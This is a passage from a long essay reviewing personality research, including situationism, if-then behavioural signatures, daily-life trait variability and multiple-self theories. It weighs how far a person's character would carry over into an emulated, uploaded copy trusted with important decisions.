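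That conclusion depends on the result being right, and it probably isn't, at least at that size. The figures amount to a correlation of 0.85 between finding a dime and helping. According to Funder, a large review found that effects in social psychology experiments average 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.15, which puts the dime more than four standard deviations above the average. Levin and Isen found in 1975 that people who had found a dime were more likely to post a letter somebody had left behind. But when Blevins and Murphy repeated the phone booth experiment in 1974, and Weyant and Clark did so in 1977, finding a dime made no reliable difference. In the same review, the effect of a good mood on helping was 0.26, a much more believable figure for the effect of a dime.

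In 1983, Funder and Daniel Ozer had already questioned whether even the sound experiments supported situationism. Mischel's side argued that trait correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 were too small to matter, so Funder and Ozer converted famous situational effects to correlations as well. The effect of hurry on the seminarians was 0.39, and the effect of the number of bystanders on whether someone helps in an emergency was 0.38. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, the effects of the victim's isolation and the closeness of the person giving orders were 0.42 and 0.36. By the standard Mischel's side applied to traits, these situational effects would also be too small to matter.

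This reply succeeds against the claim that situations matter much more than traits do. It also shows how misleading the correlation scale can be, because a correlation of 0.39 corresponded to a drop from 63% to 10% in the share of students who stopped to help. Funder argues that a trait correlation of 0.40 is useful too, because it would let an employer predict with 70% accuracy who will succeed. That figure assumes that the trait and the outcome are each split into two equal halves, and that 0.40 is the correlation between these two-way splits. If both instead follow a bell curve, the same correlation gives about 63% accuracy. Either figure would help an employer filling fifty posts, but an error rate of 30% or more is hard to accept if the plan is to make many copies of one person.

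### From experiments to fragmented characters

Philosophers joined the debate because an old tradition in ethics seems to depend on its outcome. Aristotle held that a virtue is a settled state of character, and that a person who has it acts well even when doing so is hardest. Gilbert Harman attacked this view in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999). As Athanassoulis explains in *A Response to Harman*, Harman's evidence is two experiments in which situations appear to explain behaviour better than traits do. Harman says that people who explain behaviour by character commit the fundamental attribution error, the habit of overlooking the situation and confidently attributing an act to the person. According to his abstract on PhilArchive, there is no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense, and since believing in them "leads to much evil", we should train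 ourselves to stop.

This view goes further than the experiments can support. For Harman, people have different characters only if they are disposed to act differently in the same circumstances. In the seminary study, 10 of the 22 students in the same circumstances stopped, but the experimenters tested each student only once, so nobody can tell whether those 10 were more compassionate than the rest. Experiments that could not have revealed character traits provide no evidence that traits don't exist. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, adds that there are good reasons to doubt that the fundamental attribution error pervades everyday judgements of people, as opposed to judgements in a laboratory.

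Doris's more careful argument is that we are rarely justified in believing that a person has a broad trait such as compassion. To say that someone is compassionate, he writes, is to say that they will act compassionately in situations that call for it, with a probability well above chance. The best evidence for this is consistent behaviour across many different situations, including some in which most people fail to act that way. Good behaviour in easy situations is weak evidence, because the situation may explain it. But when psychologists have watched people systematically in varied situations, they have mostly found inconsistency.

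Doris does allow for narrow traits, which he calls local. Someone might reliably help a stranger pick up dropped papers after finding a coin, and reliably not help otherwise. Doris describes such a person as "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate". The answer-key result of 0.79 supports local traits better than the coin study does. Since a person's local traits can differ in moral quality, Doris thinks that character is usually fragmented. He mentions Eduard Wirths, a doctor who secretly treated Jewish patients after the Nazis had made it illegal, and who became a war criminal at Auschwitz.

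Doris argues that our friends seem consistent because we mostly see them in a limited and fairly regular range of situations, and we mistake the regularity of those situations for consistency of character. If he is right, a person with a fragmented character could seem to have an integrated one for decades, until uploading removed the surroundings that had kept their behavior regular.

Defenders of virtue have tried to define it by something the experiments do not test. One proposal is that a virtuous person reliably sees what matters in a situation, even if they sometimes fail to act on it. Doris replies that some hurried seminarians may not have noticed that the man needed help, in which case the situation affected what they saw as well as what they did. He also thinks it would be odd to admire someone for perceptions that made no difference to their conduct.

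Another proposal is that virtue is real but rare. The experiments then show only that most people lack it, as Aristotle would have expected. Doris objects that a rare ideal has little to do with how ordinary people develop, and that much of the appeal of virtue ethics comes from its promise of a realistic psychology. This objection matters less for emulation than for ethics, because a plan to copy trusted people needs only a few exceptional individuals and could succeed even if Doris were right about almost everyone. Those individuals would be hard to recognise, and by Doris's standard they would have to prove themselves in situations where most people fail.

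Christian Miller, in books published since 2013, argues that most people have broad and lasting traits that are neither virtues nor vices, which he calls mixed traits. On his account, a typical person is disposed to cheat when the gain is worthwhile and discovery is unlikely, but also to keep thinking of themselves as honest. They therefore cheat a little when they can, and less when something reminds them of their standards. Some of the evidence that reminders reduce cheating is weak. In a well-known 2008 experiment, students who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat on a later task, but a 2018 replication across many laboratories found no such effect.

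Miller's picture is a better guide to new situations than Doris's, because a mixed trait depends on motives, such as wanting money and wanting to feel honest, that an emulated person would keep. A local trait tied to answer keys implies nothing about a setting without them. Miller's picture also implies that someone who behaved well partly because others might find out could behave worse once they could act unobserved.

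### Whether the same people keep cheating

In newer experiments on cheating, participants typically roll a die or toss a coin in private and report the result, and some results pay more than others. Nobody can prove that any one person lied, since an honest person can be lucky. But if 75% of a large group report the winning side of a fair coin, researchers can infer that about half of those who lost lied.

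This design makes people look less consistent than they are. Suppose half of a group always claim to have won and the other half always tell the truth. Everyone is perfectly consistent, but the truthful half win about half their tosses by chance, so the correlation between people's reports on two separate tosses would be only 0.33. If everyone tossed ten times on each occasion and the researchers compared the totals, the correlation would rise to 0.83. So a low correlation between two short cheating tasks is weak evidence that people are inconsistent, and some of the low correlations in older research may have the same explanation.

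Allowing for this, the evidence now favours the view that some people really are more inclined to cheat than others. In a study published in 2016, Jan Potters and Jan Stoop deliberately overpaid some participants by bank transfer after an experiment, then asked them by email whether the amount was correct. Those who had cheated in the laboratory were less likely to report the overpayment. In 2018 Alain Cohn and Michel Maréchal found that pupils who cheated on a coin-tossing task were more likely to misbehave at school. In the same year Zhixin Dai and colleagues found that people who cheated on laboratory tasks were more likely to dodge fares on public transport.

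*Cheat, Cheat, Repeat*, a large study by Isabel Thielmann and colleagues, tested consistency more directly by measuring the same people's cheating more than once. People were fairly consistent across situations with a comparable structure. Personality also predicts cheating to some extent. When Daniel Heck and colleagues combined 16 studies with about 5,000 participants in 2018, people who scored higher on honesty-humility, the proposed sixth broad trait, were less likely to lie for money.

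These results count against Harman and against the strongest reading of Hartshorne and May. They are less of a problem for Doris, because most of the situations are similar, with a small gain, little chance of discovery, and no obvious victim. A person who refuses to lie about a coin for a few euros has shown something real about themselves, but they might still hide a disaster from the public, and no experiment can put ordinary participants in that position.

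### When one decision matters most

Funder argues that judgements of character are usually about the long run. Someone choosing a flatmate wants to know how a person generally behaves, and can put up with an occasional bad day. Similar reasoning would apply to an emulated person who answered thousands of routine questions, provided that someone could correct the occasional mistake. But some of the proposals need a trusted copy for a critical period in which one or two decisions might matter more than all the rest.

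To see how much a good record helps, suppose people differ in their chance of acting honestly when moderately tempted. Their chances form a smooth hump around 50%, spread out just enough that two single acts by the same person correlate at 0.2. A person we know nothing about has a 50% chance of acting honestly. That rises to 60% after we have seen one honest act, and to 90% after 16 out of 16, a record only about 18 people in 1,000 would have. The rise from 50% to 90% is large, and a good reason to choose carefully whom to copy. Still, if someone made 1,000 copies of one of those people, and noise let the copies behave differently, we should expect about 100 of them to be dishonest the next time.

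This assumes that the next temptation is like the earlier ones. If it is different, the record may be far less useful for predicting it. Suppose that the 16 everyday acts correlate at 0.2 with one another but at only 0.05 with a decision made in an emergency. The average of all 16 then correlates with the emergency decision at 0.10, and even an unlimited number of everyday acts would raise this only to 0.11. Psychologists use the term "strong situation" for one whose pressures are supposed to make most people act alike, and a person's record in ordinary life may be least useful there.

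A record of sixteen decisions made under serious pressure would predict the seventeenth better than any number of kept appointments would. But few people face that many such decisions, and staging them would often be unethical.

Doris recommends relying on character less. He imagines someone whose spouse is away and who is invited to dinner by a colleague they have been flirting with. Someone who trusts their own fidelity might go. Doris thinks they would do better to decline over the phone, while they are calm, because good values have more influence on whether they enter the situation than on what they do once they are drinking. For a trusted emulation, this means deciding in advance which circumstances to keep it out of, and getting the person to agree to those limits before the upload.

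He admits that this has limits, because dangerous situations often look harmless. Being a few minutes late, for example, doesn't feel like a moral test. People learn which situations bring out the worst in them by living through similar ones, and no one has yet lived as software, so an emulated person would have particular trouble recognizing these situations.

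## The view that the stable thing is a pattern of responses

Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book had started the argument over situations, came to think that psychologists had overlooked consistency in how a person's behavior changes from one situation to another. They expected an aggressive boy to be more aggressive than other boys in every situation. When he wasn't, trait researchers treated the variation as error and averaged it out, while situationists took it as a sign that he had little or no aggressive character. Hardly anyone checked whether his behavior varied in the same way each time.

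*Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes two hypothetical people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly towards people who have power over him, and the other does the opposite. Anyone who meant to copy one of them and put the copy in charge of something would want to know about this difference, which their average scores don't show.

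### How one network can produce different behaviour

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, proposed that the thing that stays the same in a person is a network of mental parts. They list five kinds:

- ways of interpreting oneself, other people and events
- expectations and beliefs, including beliefs about what one can manage
- feelings, including bodily reactions
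- goals and values
- skills and plans, including plans for controlling oneself

People differ in how easily each part of the network becomes active and in how the parts affect one another. Situations influence behaviour only through this network. Some feature of the situation activates an interpretation, which activates expectations and feelings, and these activate certain goals and plans.

Ana, from the invented example at the start, gives way to her boss and stands firm with her friends. On this theory, an objection from her boss might strike her as a threat. She expects to lose her job if she argues, feels anxious, and cares more about keeping the job than about being right, so she agrees. When a friend objects, she takes it as teasing, expects no harm from arguing, and enjoys herself, so she argues. She wants to be both right and safe in both settings, and how she interprets the other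 person determines which goal guides her.

Mischel and Shoda therefore define a situation by what it means to the person. By this definition, "criticism from someone who can dismiss me" is a situation but "the office" is not. Such criticism can happen in an office, at a family dinner, or in Ana's imagination while she plans what to say tomorrow. Anyone who knew how she responds to it could predict her behaviour in places where nobody had watched her, including, in principle, inside a computer. The network grows out of temperament and everything a person has learned, so it can presumably keep changing, but much more slowly than situations do.

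Computer simulations of such networks produce both kinds of consistency that psychologists observe, a typical level of some behaviour and a lasting profile of ups and downs around it. This is modest support, because it shows only that such a network could generate human behaviour, and a theory with so many adjustable connections could fit almost any behaviour after the fact. The theory needs a prediction that could fail, and the clearest one is that a person's if-then profile should repeat itself.

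### The summer camp

In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys at a summer camp, whom he had followed through 21 situations to see whether the outgoing ones were outgoing everywhere. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14. According to Mischel, the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to change fields. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright later studied behavior at a summer camp using video cameras and computers, and published their analysis of if-then profiles in 1994.

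The camp was a residential treatment programme for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems, mostly involving aggression and self-control. Observers followed each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

To decide which situations to compare, the researchers first asked children and staff to describe particular children as fully as they could, and noted every condition attached to a description, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two features kept coming up: whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether the other person was an adult or a child. The researchers used these to choose five situations: a peer teasing or threatening the child, a peer making a friendly approach, an adult praising the child, an adult warning the child, and an adult excluding the child from the group for a while.

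Nearly all children get angrier when someone teases them than when someone praises them, and this says nothing about any one child. So the researchers converted each child's behaviour in each situation into a standard score, which is the distance from the camp average for that situation, measured in standard deviations. A child's five scores make up a profile. To see whether the profile lasted, they divided the occasions into two separate sets, calculated a profile from each, and correlated the two. Mischel and Shoda reproduce the profiles of two of the children for verbal aggression:

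| If... | then Child 9... | then Child 28... |
|---|---|---|
| an adult gives a warning | is far more aggressive than other children (over 2 standard deviations above average) | is not particularly aggressive |
| a peer makes a friendly approach | is less aggressive than average | is at their most aggressive, compared with other children |
| Correlation between the two profiles | 0.89 | 0.49 |

A counsellor who knew only that both children were "aggressive" would misjudge them about half the time. Adults need to handle Child 9 carefully and to watch Child 28 when other children want to play.

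These individual correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on only five pairs of scores. If a child's two profiles were just noise, they would still correlate at 0.49 or more about one time in five, and at 0.89 or more about one time in fifty. The averages over all the children are better evidence. If variation around a child's general level were only error, the average correlation would be zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. All four are larger than chance would easily explain.

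The profiles for verbal aggression and compliance were just as stable when the researchers used only the three unpleasant situations, at 0.48 and 0.45. So the stability did not come only from children responding differently to pleasant and unpleasant situations. One child might reliably defy a warning but accept exclusion, while another might do the reverse. Whining and prosocial talk showed no clear pattern within the unpleasant situations.

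An average of 0.47 means, roughly, that if a child was more aggressive in one kind of situation than they generally were, the odds were about two to one that this would happen again on other occasions. The pattern is real but noisy. The children were in treatment for aggression, so they probably showed more of it, and in more varied forms, than most people do. Both sets of occasions came from a single summer.

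Mischel and Shoda found a similar pattern when they went back to the Carleton College records of students' conscientiousness. Among the 63 students, those who described themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others. But their if-then profiles had a stability of nearly 0.5, while the others' profiles had almost none. A person who claims to be "always the same" may be right in that they always treat deadlines one way and housework another. Someone interviewing candidates for emulation could easily mistake that claim for a promise to behave the same way everywhere.

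### Many reports from the same person

The psychologist William Fleeson collects people's own reports of their behaviour in daily life. In the studies described in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004), participants carry a handheld computer for a few weeks. Several times a day they rate, from 1 to 7, how well each of the five broad traits describes their behaviour at that moment. The result is a distribution for each person on each trait, showing how often they acted at each level of it.

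These distributions are wide. A typical person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than average behaviour differed between people, and about as much as the person's emotions did. *The Implications of Big-Five Standing for the Distribution of Trait Manifestation* (Fleeson and Gallagher, 2009) drew on fifteen studies of this kind and reported that the typical individual "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states" (quoted in *How Stable, Really?*).

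People's behavior changes with the occasion, and so does how they rank against one another. Funder expects the most talkative person at a party to be the most talkative in a queue as well. Fleeson thinks this is unlikely for a party and a seminar, because Mischel had found low correlations between situations. The most talkative guest will probably talk more than average in the seminar, but someone else will probably talk the most.

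Fleeson averaged each person's reports over a week, and these averages typically correlated at about 0.9 with the next week's. He concluded that the situationists were right about single moments and the trait researchers were right about averages.

### The intraclass correlation

A single number connects these two findings. The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation in momentary states that lies between people, not within them:

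intraclass correlation = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

Suppose people rate how sociable they are being on Fleeson's scale. Their long-run averages have a variance of 0.6, and one person's reports have a variance of 1.4 around their own average. The total variance is 2.0, so the intraclass correlation is 0.6/2.0, or 0.30.

The typical difference between two random moments from the same person, meaning the square root of the average squared difference, is √(2 × 1.4), or about 1.67 points. For one random moment each from two strangers, it is √(2 × 2.0), or 2 points. So two moments from one person differ about 84% as much as moments from two strangers. In general, this ratio is the square root of 1 minus the intraclass correlation.

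Averages are much more stable than single moments. One person's average over 50 moments typically lies within about a quarter of a point of their average over another 50, while two strangers' averages typically differ by about 1.1 points. The Spearman-Brown formula, with the intraclass correlation as *r*, gives a correlation of 0.955 between two such averages. Even three reports a day for a week, 21 in all, would give 0.90, which is about what Fleeson found. So his weekly correlations are what we should expect from people who, at any given moment, are barely more like themselves than like strangers.

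All of this assumes that the moments are independent, but real moments are not. Someone who answers five prompts during one long argument gives little more information than someone who answers one. If 50 reports contain only as much information as 10 independent ones, the correlation between averages falls to about 0.81.

Estimates of the intraclass correlation also vary a lot. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite earlier values of 0.18 to 0.33 for states on the five traits. In their own study of everyday life, they found values of 0.48 to 0.58, based on 72,211 reports from 1,596 people aged roughly 18 to 40, collected in up to five waves about five months apart. The table shows what these figures would mean if the moments were independent.

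| Intraclass correlation | Where it comes from | Two moments of one person differ, compared with two strangers | Correlation between averages of 50 moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | Lowest earlier value | 91% as much | 0.92 |
| 0.33 | Highest earlier value | 82% as much | 0.96 |
| 0.48 | Everyday study, extraversion | 72% as much | 0.98 |
| 0.58 | Everyday study, agreeableness | 65% as much | 0.99 |

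At the higher values, people vary about as much within themselves as they differ from one another, so Fleeson's claim that they vary more is not a general law. Bauditz and colleagues do not explain the gap. It may come partly from measurement error, which the calculation counts as variation within people, so a poor questionnaire makes everybody look more changeable. The wording may also contribute. Participants in the everyday study placed themselves between opposites, such as "shy" and "sociable", according to which word described them better, and this may have led some to describe themselves in general.

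*How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* fits the second explanation. The study found that differences between people accounted for 54% to 67% of the variation in experiences related to the five traits, but only 31% to 55% of the variation in behaviours. The same people seem steadier or more changeable depending on what researchers ask them about.

Bauditz and colleagues also ran a laboratory study, in which 186 students met online in small groups once a week for six weeks to discuss set topics. The share of variation between people ranged from 0.29 to 0.56. This was no larger than in everyday life, although the students were all in much the same situation and so might be expected to vary less from one report to the next. But the two studies used different questionnaires, and the laboratory one had only two questions per trait, so we can't tell from this comparison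 whether ordinary surroundings make people more variable or less.

### Whether the consistency belongs to the person

A person's weekly averages might also agree because their weeks are alike. A teacher who spends every weekday in front of a class will report being assertive week after week, but might report something very different in another job. If this explained Fleeson's 0.9, the stability would come from the teacher's timetable, which an emulation would not carry over.

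Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, tested this by bringing 97 people into a laboratory for 20 hour-long sessions each. The researchers controlled the surroundings, so participants could not make their behavior consistent by choosing where to spend the hour. Another 183 people observed and rated their behavior. The features of each person's distribution still correlated at about 0.80 from one set of sessions to another, and Fleeson and Law attribute this consistency to the person rather than the situation.

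Observers also found that most of the variation in behaviour was within each person rather than between people, as self-reports had suggested. So the changes are visible to others as well as felt by the person.

This is the best evidence in this literature that a person's average manner would survive a change of surroundings. But it covers 20 hours, and the participants went home to their usual friends and jobs after each one. Wright and Jackson found that people's chosen surroundings help keep them consistent over years, and a laboratory study this short could not show what happens when someone loses those surroundings for good.

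Fleeson later combined his approach with Mischel and Shoda's. In *Whole trait theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) argue that a trait has two sides. The descriptive side is the distribution of a person's states. The explanatory side is the set of mental processes, such as goals and interpretations, that produce those states in response to situations.

The theory needs both sides because a distribution leaves out which state goes with which situation. If Ana's scores with her boss and with her friends were swapped, her distribution would be the same, but she would be much more useful to have present when her boss proposes something dangerous.

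### Measuring situations and the patterns people show in them

To find someone's if-then pattern in everyday life, a researcher has to measure the situation (the "if") as well as the response (the "then"). Researchers can record plain facts, such as who is there, where they are and what they are doing. But the same meeting may feel like an ordeal to one person and an opportunity to another, so psychologists usually ask participants how they perceive the situation. Bauditz and colleagues used a common set of eight questions, known as DIAMONDS after their subjects: duty, intellect, adversity, mating, positivity, negativity, deception and sociality. Participants rate, for instance, how far "work needs to be done" or "someone can be deceived".

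A person may report a lot of adversity because they have quarrelsome colleagues or because they hear criticism in neutral remarks. Researchers call the situations a person encounters "situation contact" and the person's interpretation of them "situation construal". To separate the two, some researchers have asked other people to rate a participant's situations, either strangers working from written descriptions or people who were present. Any difference between the participant's rating and theirs is a rough measure of construal.

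Bauditz and colleagues instead compared their laboratory discussions, where contact was nearly the same for everyone, with everyday life, where it varied more. They looked at 40 links between a perception and a state, such as feeling more sociable when a situation seems friendlier. The links were similar in the two studies, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two sets, so people's interpretations seem to account for most of them. The links were also weak, with an average standardised size of about 0.09. Because participants rated the situation and themselves at the same moment, a bad mood could have affected both answers. In earlier work, several such links shrank or disappeared once researchers took momentary feelings into account.

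Some links changed direction depending on the facts of the situation. At moments when people felt more duty, they were more conscientious if they were working but less conscientious if they were relaxing. Averaging over both activities would have hidden these opposite patterns, which is much the same complaint Mischel and Shoda made about averaging behaviour.

The theory also requires people to differ in these links, and for those differences to last. Researchers used 32,052 reports from 952 people, collected in five studies of everyday life, to estimate how strongly each person's states rose or fell with each of the eight perceptions. People differed considerably, but the average reliability of the estimates was only 0.47, so a little over half of the apparent differences between people were noise. Even after a correction for that noise, the stability of the patterns over a short period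 was 0.43. If a person's response was stronger than average in one period, there was only about a 64% chance that it would be stronger than average in the next.

These patterns were only weakly and inconsistently related to people's scores on questionnaires measuring the five traits, so a researcher who wants to know a person's if-then pattern has to observe it.

Mischel and Shoda have a reply, since they warned in 1995 that the patterns will be unstable if researchers choose features of situations that mean nothing to the people they study. Eight general questions may miss what matters to Ana, which is whether the person objecting can dismiss her. The camp researchers took care to find out which features mattered to the children. Their average of 0.47 for verbal aggression was not corrected for noise, so the true stability there was probably higher. Other researchers have found that the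 more similar situations are in function, the more consistently people respond to them, even after accounting for trait scores. But this reply could excuse any failure, since one can always say that the researchers picked the wrong features. It is convincing only when they have chosen the features in advance, as they did at the camp.

In a more controlled test, *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions* (Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues, 2024), 622 people in one study and 818 in another responded to the same pictures of situations or first-person videos. A large part of the variation in people's states came from individuals reacting in their own way to particular situations, beyond their general tendencies and the way people generally reacted to those situations. When the researchers tried to explain these individual reactions by combining a particular trait with a particular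 feature of the situation, the effects were very small.

People watching a video of a confrontation risk nothing, and they may imagine reactions that they would not actually have. Breil, Geukes and colleagues, who studied sociable behaviour, write that there is little evidence for such combined effects in real social interactions. They probably mean effects closer to the very small ones that Kuper and colleagues found than to the large individual reactions, so the two findings may not conflict.

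On balance, if-then patterns exist, but current methods measure them much less well than they measure averages. A few weeks of reports are enough to show how sociable someone generally is. Learning how that person behaves when frightened, flattered or unobserved would take far more observation, at the moments when people are least likely to stop and answer a questionnaire.

### Whether strong situations mute traits

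Mischel also introduced the idea of strong situations, such as a red traffic light, in which pressure supposedly makes most people act alike. If the idea is right, a person's pattern of responses matters in ordinary life but not in the emergencies for which someone might want a trusted emulation.

The claim can easily become circular. If psychologists call a situation strong because everyone in it acts alike, they have not explained why everyone acts alike. Researchers who study workplaces avoid this by asking employees separately how clear their instructions are, how much freedom they have, and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

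It also does not distinguish between two possibilities. People may act more alike, leaving few differences to predict, or traits may become worse at predicting the differences that remain. The camp provides a clear example of the first. Only one child all summer responded with physical aggression when praised by an adult, so the researchers could not calculate profiles of physical aggression across all five situations. That child may still have been quite predictable.

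Evidence that traits predict less in strong situations is mixed. In 2009 William Cooper and Michael Withey reviewed the research and found little good support for the claim, though many psychologists treated it as established. In the same year Rustin Meyer and colleagues reported that conscientiousness predicted job performance better in occupations that constrain people less, which supports the claim. Kuper and colleagues found that the links between traits and states consistently differed between situations, but these differences were smaller than the differences in how individuals reacted.

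Bauditz and colleagues describe their online discussions as a relatively strong situation for adversity, mating and deception, because the students hardly differed in how their states changed when they perceived these things. They also report that such perceptions were rare. A setting where people rarely perceive a threat reveals little about how differently they would respond to one, so the similarity in their responses is weak evidence that the setting muted differences between students.

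Situations do seem to weaken the effect of traits somewhat, but there is no good evidence that they eliminate it, and a situation can be alarming without being strong. The invented order that 650 of 1,000 people obeyed would be a weak situation by the first test, since 35% refused. A 65 to 35 split on a yes-or-no choice has about 91% of the variance of an even split. Something must explain who refuses, and it may well be what the order means to each person.

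An emulated person with great power, no supervisor and no established customs to follow would be in a very weak situation. If freedom from constraint does bring out traits, the copy's character would affect its behavior more than the original's ever did.

### Motives or only manner

Most of this evidence is about how people behave, and only indirectly about what they want. Fleeson's participants rate how talkative, hardworking or calm they are being. A doctor may be gentle with patients, brusque with colleagues and silent at home, all because she wants to do her job well. Two people can also behave alike and want different things, like the tax inspector and the forger who both check their work. So neither wide swings in people's states nor weekly averages that correlate at 0.9 are evidence for or against a motivational core.

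The camp study comes a little closer to measuring character, because compliance with adults and aggression towards peers are behaviours that people judge morally. But the observers recorded what the children did, not why they did it. The study also did not measure goals and values separately, although they are part of the network in Mischel and Shoda's theory.

Mendoza-Denton and Mischel, in *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception*, found that observers who learned about somebody's stable if-then pattern used it to infer that person's motives and traits. If a man is charming to his superiors and rude to waiters, most of us conclude that he wants something from his superiors. This is a sensible way to choose whom to trust, and better than relying on an average impression. But observers in such a study are guessing at a motive nobody has measured independently.

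Researchers have begun to extend the approach to character. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* applies whole trait theory to character strengths such as honesty and kindness, treating each as a distribution with an average and a spread. It also notes a continuing debate over what averages of momentary reports measure. The difficulty is worse for honesty than for talkativeness, because a dishonest person has a reason to misreport.

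The theory allows for a core. Mischel writes that the parts of the network form a hierarchy according to how much they matter to the person's priorities and goals. A goal near the top might guide Ana with her boss, with her friends and in an emergency. But he also writes that the "self" active when someone visits their mother for the holidays differs from the one active with their partner on the drive home. He treats both as states of a single network, which assumes that the parts stay connected, so that what the person knows and values in one setting is still available in the other.

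## The view that a person is several selves

Some therapists and psychologists take the word "self" more literally than Mischel does. They think that a healthy adult is made up of several selves with their own feelings and aims, and that feeling like one person is an achievement. They regard dissociative identity disorder as an extreme form of a structure that everybody has. If they are right, people who emulate a colleague they have known for years, but only at work, may copy selves they have never met.

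### William James's social selves

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), wrote that a man has as many social selves as there are people who carry an image of him in their minds. Since those people fall into groups, in practice he has one social self for each group whose opinion he cares about. A boy who is demure in front of his parents and teachers "swears and swaggers like a pirate" with his friends.

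James thought this division could be harmonious, as when a man is tender with his children and stern with the soldiers he commands, or discordant, as when he is afraid to let one set of acquaintances know what he is like with another. His conduct might vary just as much in both cases.

A person's selves can also conflict. Someone might like to be both a millionaire and a saint, but each would get in the way of the other, so they have to choose, and from then on only failures in the chosen role hurt. James had staked everything on being a psychologist, so it mortified him when others knew more psychology than he did, but he was content to know no Greek. He adds that threats and pleas move people only if they touch one of their selves, so those who want to rule others first find out which self each person cares about most. Anyone trying to corrupt an emulated person could do the same.

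James thought a person's several selves had some unity. He ranked them, with conscience and the other lasting dispositions of the mind at the top, and he thought that everyone feels some central part of themselves that accepts or rejects whatever comes to mind. (When he tried to observe his own, he mostly noticed small movements in his head and throat.) He also thought people can defy their own family or club by imagining a better judge than the people condemning them and acting for that judge's approval. Because an imagined judge can accompany a person into any situation, it could serve as a motivational core, although James suspected that people differ a good deal in how much it matters to them.

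### What three modern versions mean by a self

The psychoanalyst Philip Bromberg, who collected his papers on the subject in *Standing in the Spaces* (1998), thought that the mind begins as a set of self-states, each with its own memories and motives. He thought good care in childhood links them, until the person moves between them without noticing. He described health as the capacity "to feel like one self while being many".

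Bromberg thinks everyone dissociates a little, losing sight of some self-states while in another. Trauma can turn this into a defence that keeps the states so far apart that the person never feels torn between them, because feeling a conflict requires holding both wishes in mind at once. In his view, a woman who plans to leave her husband every morning and is devoted to him every evening, without noticing a contradiction, would be worse off than one who agonises about it all day. His evidence is vivid, but it comes from his own patients, and an analyst who expects to meet several self-states is likely to find them.

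Richard Schwartz, a family therapist, developed Internal Family Systems in the 1980s after clients described parts of themselves that argued with one another. He treats these parts much as he would the members of a family. Some, called exiles, carry pain and shame from the past. Managers run the person's life so that the exiles stay out of sight, and firefighters react when an exile breaks through, perhaps by making the person drink or binge. Schwartz also describes a Self, which is not a part. In his account it is calm, curious and compassionate, and nothing that happens to the person can damage it. In therapy the client speaks to each part from the Self, asks what it fears, and tries to relieve it of its job.

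Schwartz insists that no part is bad, and that even a part that drives someone to drink is trying to protect them. The parts therefore share an aim and disagree about how to achieve it, so his theory is closer to the idea of one core than the word "parts" suggests. It also implies that almost anybody would be safe to emulate as long as their Self was in charge. This is hard to test, because a believer can blame any bad act on a part.

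The social psychologist Allen McConnell set out his multiple self-aspects framework in 2011. A self-aspect is something a person knows about themselves in one context, such as "me as a student" or "me with my mother", and it is linked in memory to attributes such as "shy" or "funny". When a context activates a self-aspect, its attributes come to mind and affect how the person feels and acts. McConnell claims much less than Bromberg and Schwartz do, because his self-aspects are pieces of self-knowledge without motives of their own.

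It is also the easiest of the three to test. Participants list their own self-aspects and choose attributes for each, and researchers try to predict how they will react. In experiments McConnell and colleagues published in 2009, feedback about one self-aspect also changed how people felt about other self-aspects that shared the relevant attribute. In other work with Christina Brown, attributes people considered typical of themselves came to mind more readily when the self-aspect they belonged to was active. When experimenters activated two self-aspects with opposite attributes at the same time, both attributes came to mind more readily, though one gained more than the other.

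A less well-supported prediction is Patricia Linville's proposal, from the 1980s, that people with many distinct self-aspects cope better with stress because a failure in one does not affect the others. Eshkol Rafaeli-Mor and Jennifer Steinberg reviewed the research in 2002 and found only weak and mixed support for this.

Most of these experiments measure moods or how fast words come to mind, and nearly any theory in which situations cue memories would predict similar results. Moral choices are harder for a framework of this kind to predict. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal tested one in 2014 with 128 employees of a large bank. Each tossed a coin ten times in private and could earn up to $20 for each toss they reported as a win. Those who had first answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2% of the time, against 51.6% for those who had answered questions about other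 things. If nobody reported a win as a loss, the first group misreported about 16% of their losing tosses and the second about 3%. But when Zoe Rahwan and colleagues repeated the experiment with bankers in other regions, they found no significant effect, as they reported in 2019. Evoking a role may make some people in some organisations less honest, but it does not dependably bring out a different self.

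### What trials of Internal Family Systems have tested

The best-known trial of Internal Family Systems therapy did little to test the theory behind it. Nancy Shadick and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to nine months of either the therapy or education about their illness. At the end, the therapy group had improved more in pain and physical function. A year later, they were still doing better on self-rated joint pain, depressive symptoms and self-compassion, but not on anxiety or disease activity.

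Shelley Haddock and colleagues published a small pilot trial in 2017 with depressed female college students, whose symptoms fell about as much under Internal Family Systems as under the usual therapies. Hilary Hodgdon and colleagues used the same therapy to treat 17 adults with post-traumatic stress disorder after childhood trauma. Most of those who finished no longer met the criteria for the disorder a month later, but there was no comparison group, so some might have improved anyway.

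The therapy may well help people, but none of these trials tested whether parts exist, because each compared a whole course of therapy with something else or with nothing. A closer test would give two groups equally attentive therapists and similar exercises, but have only one group talk about parts. Even if that group did better, a simpler explanation would be that saying "a part of me is furious" makes fury easier to examine without shame, whether or not the part exists.

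### How people describe themselves in different roles

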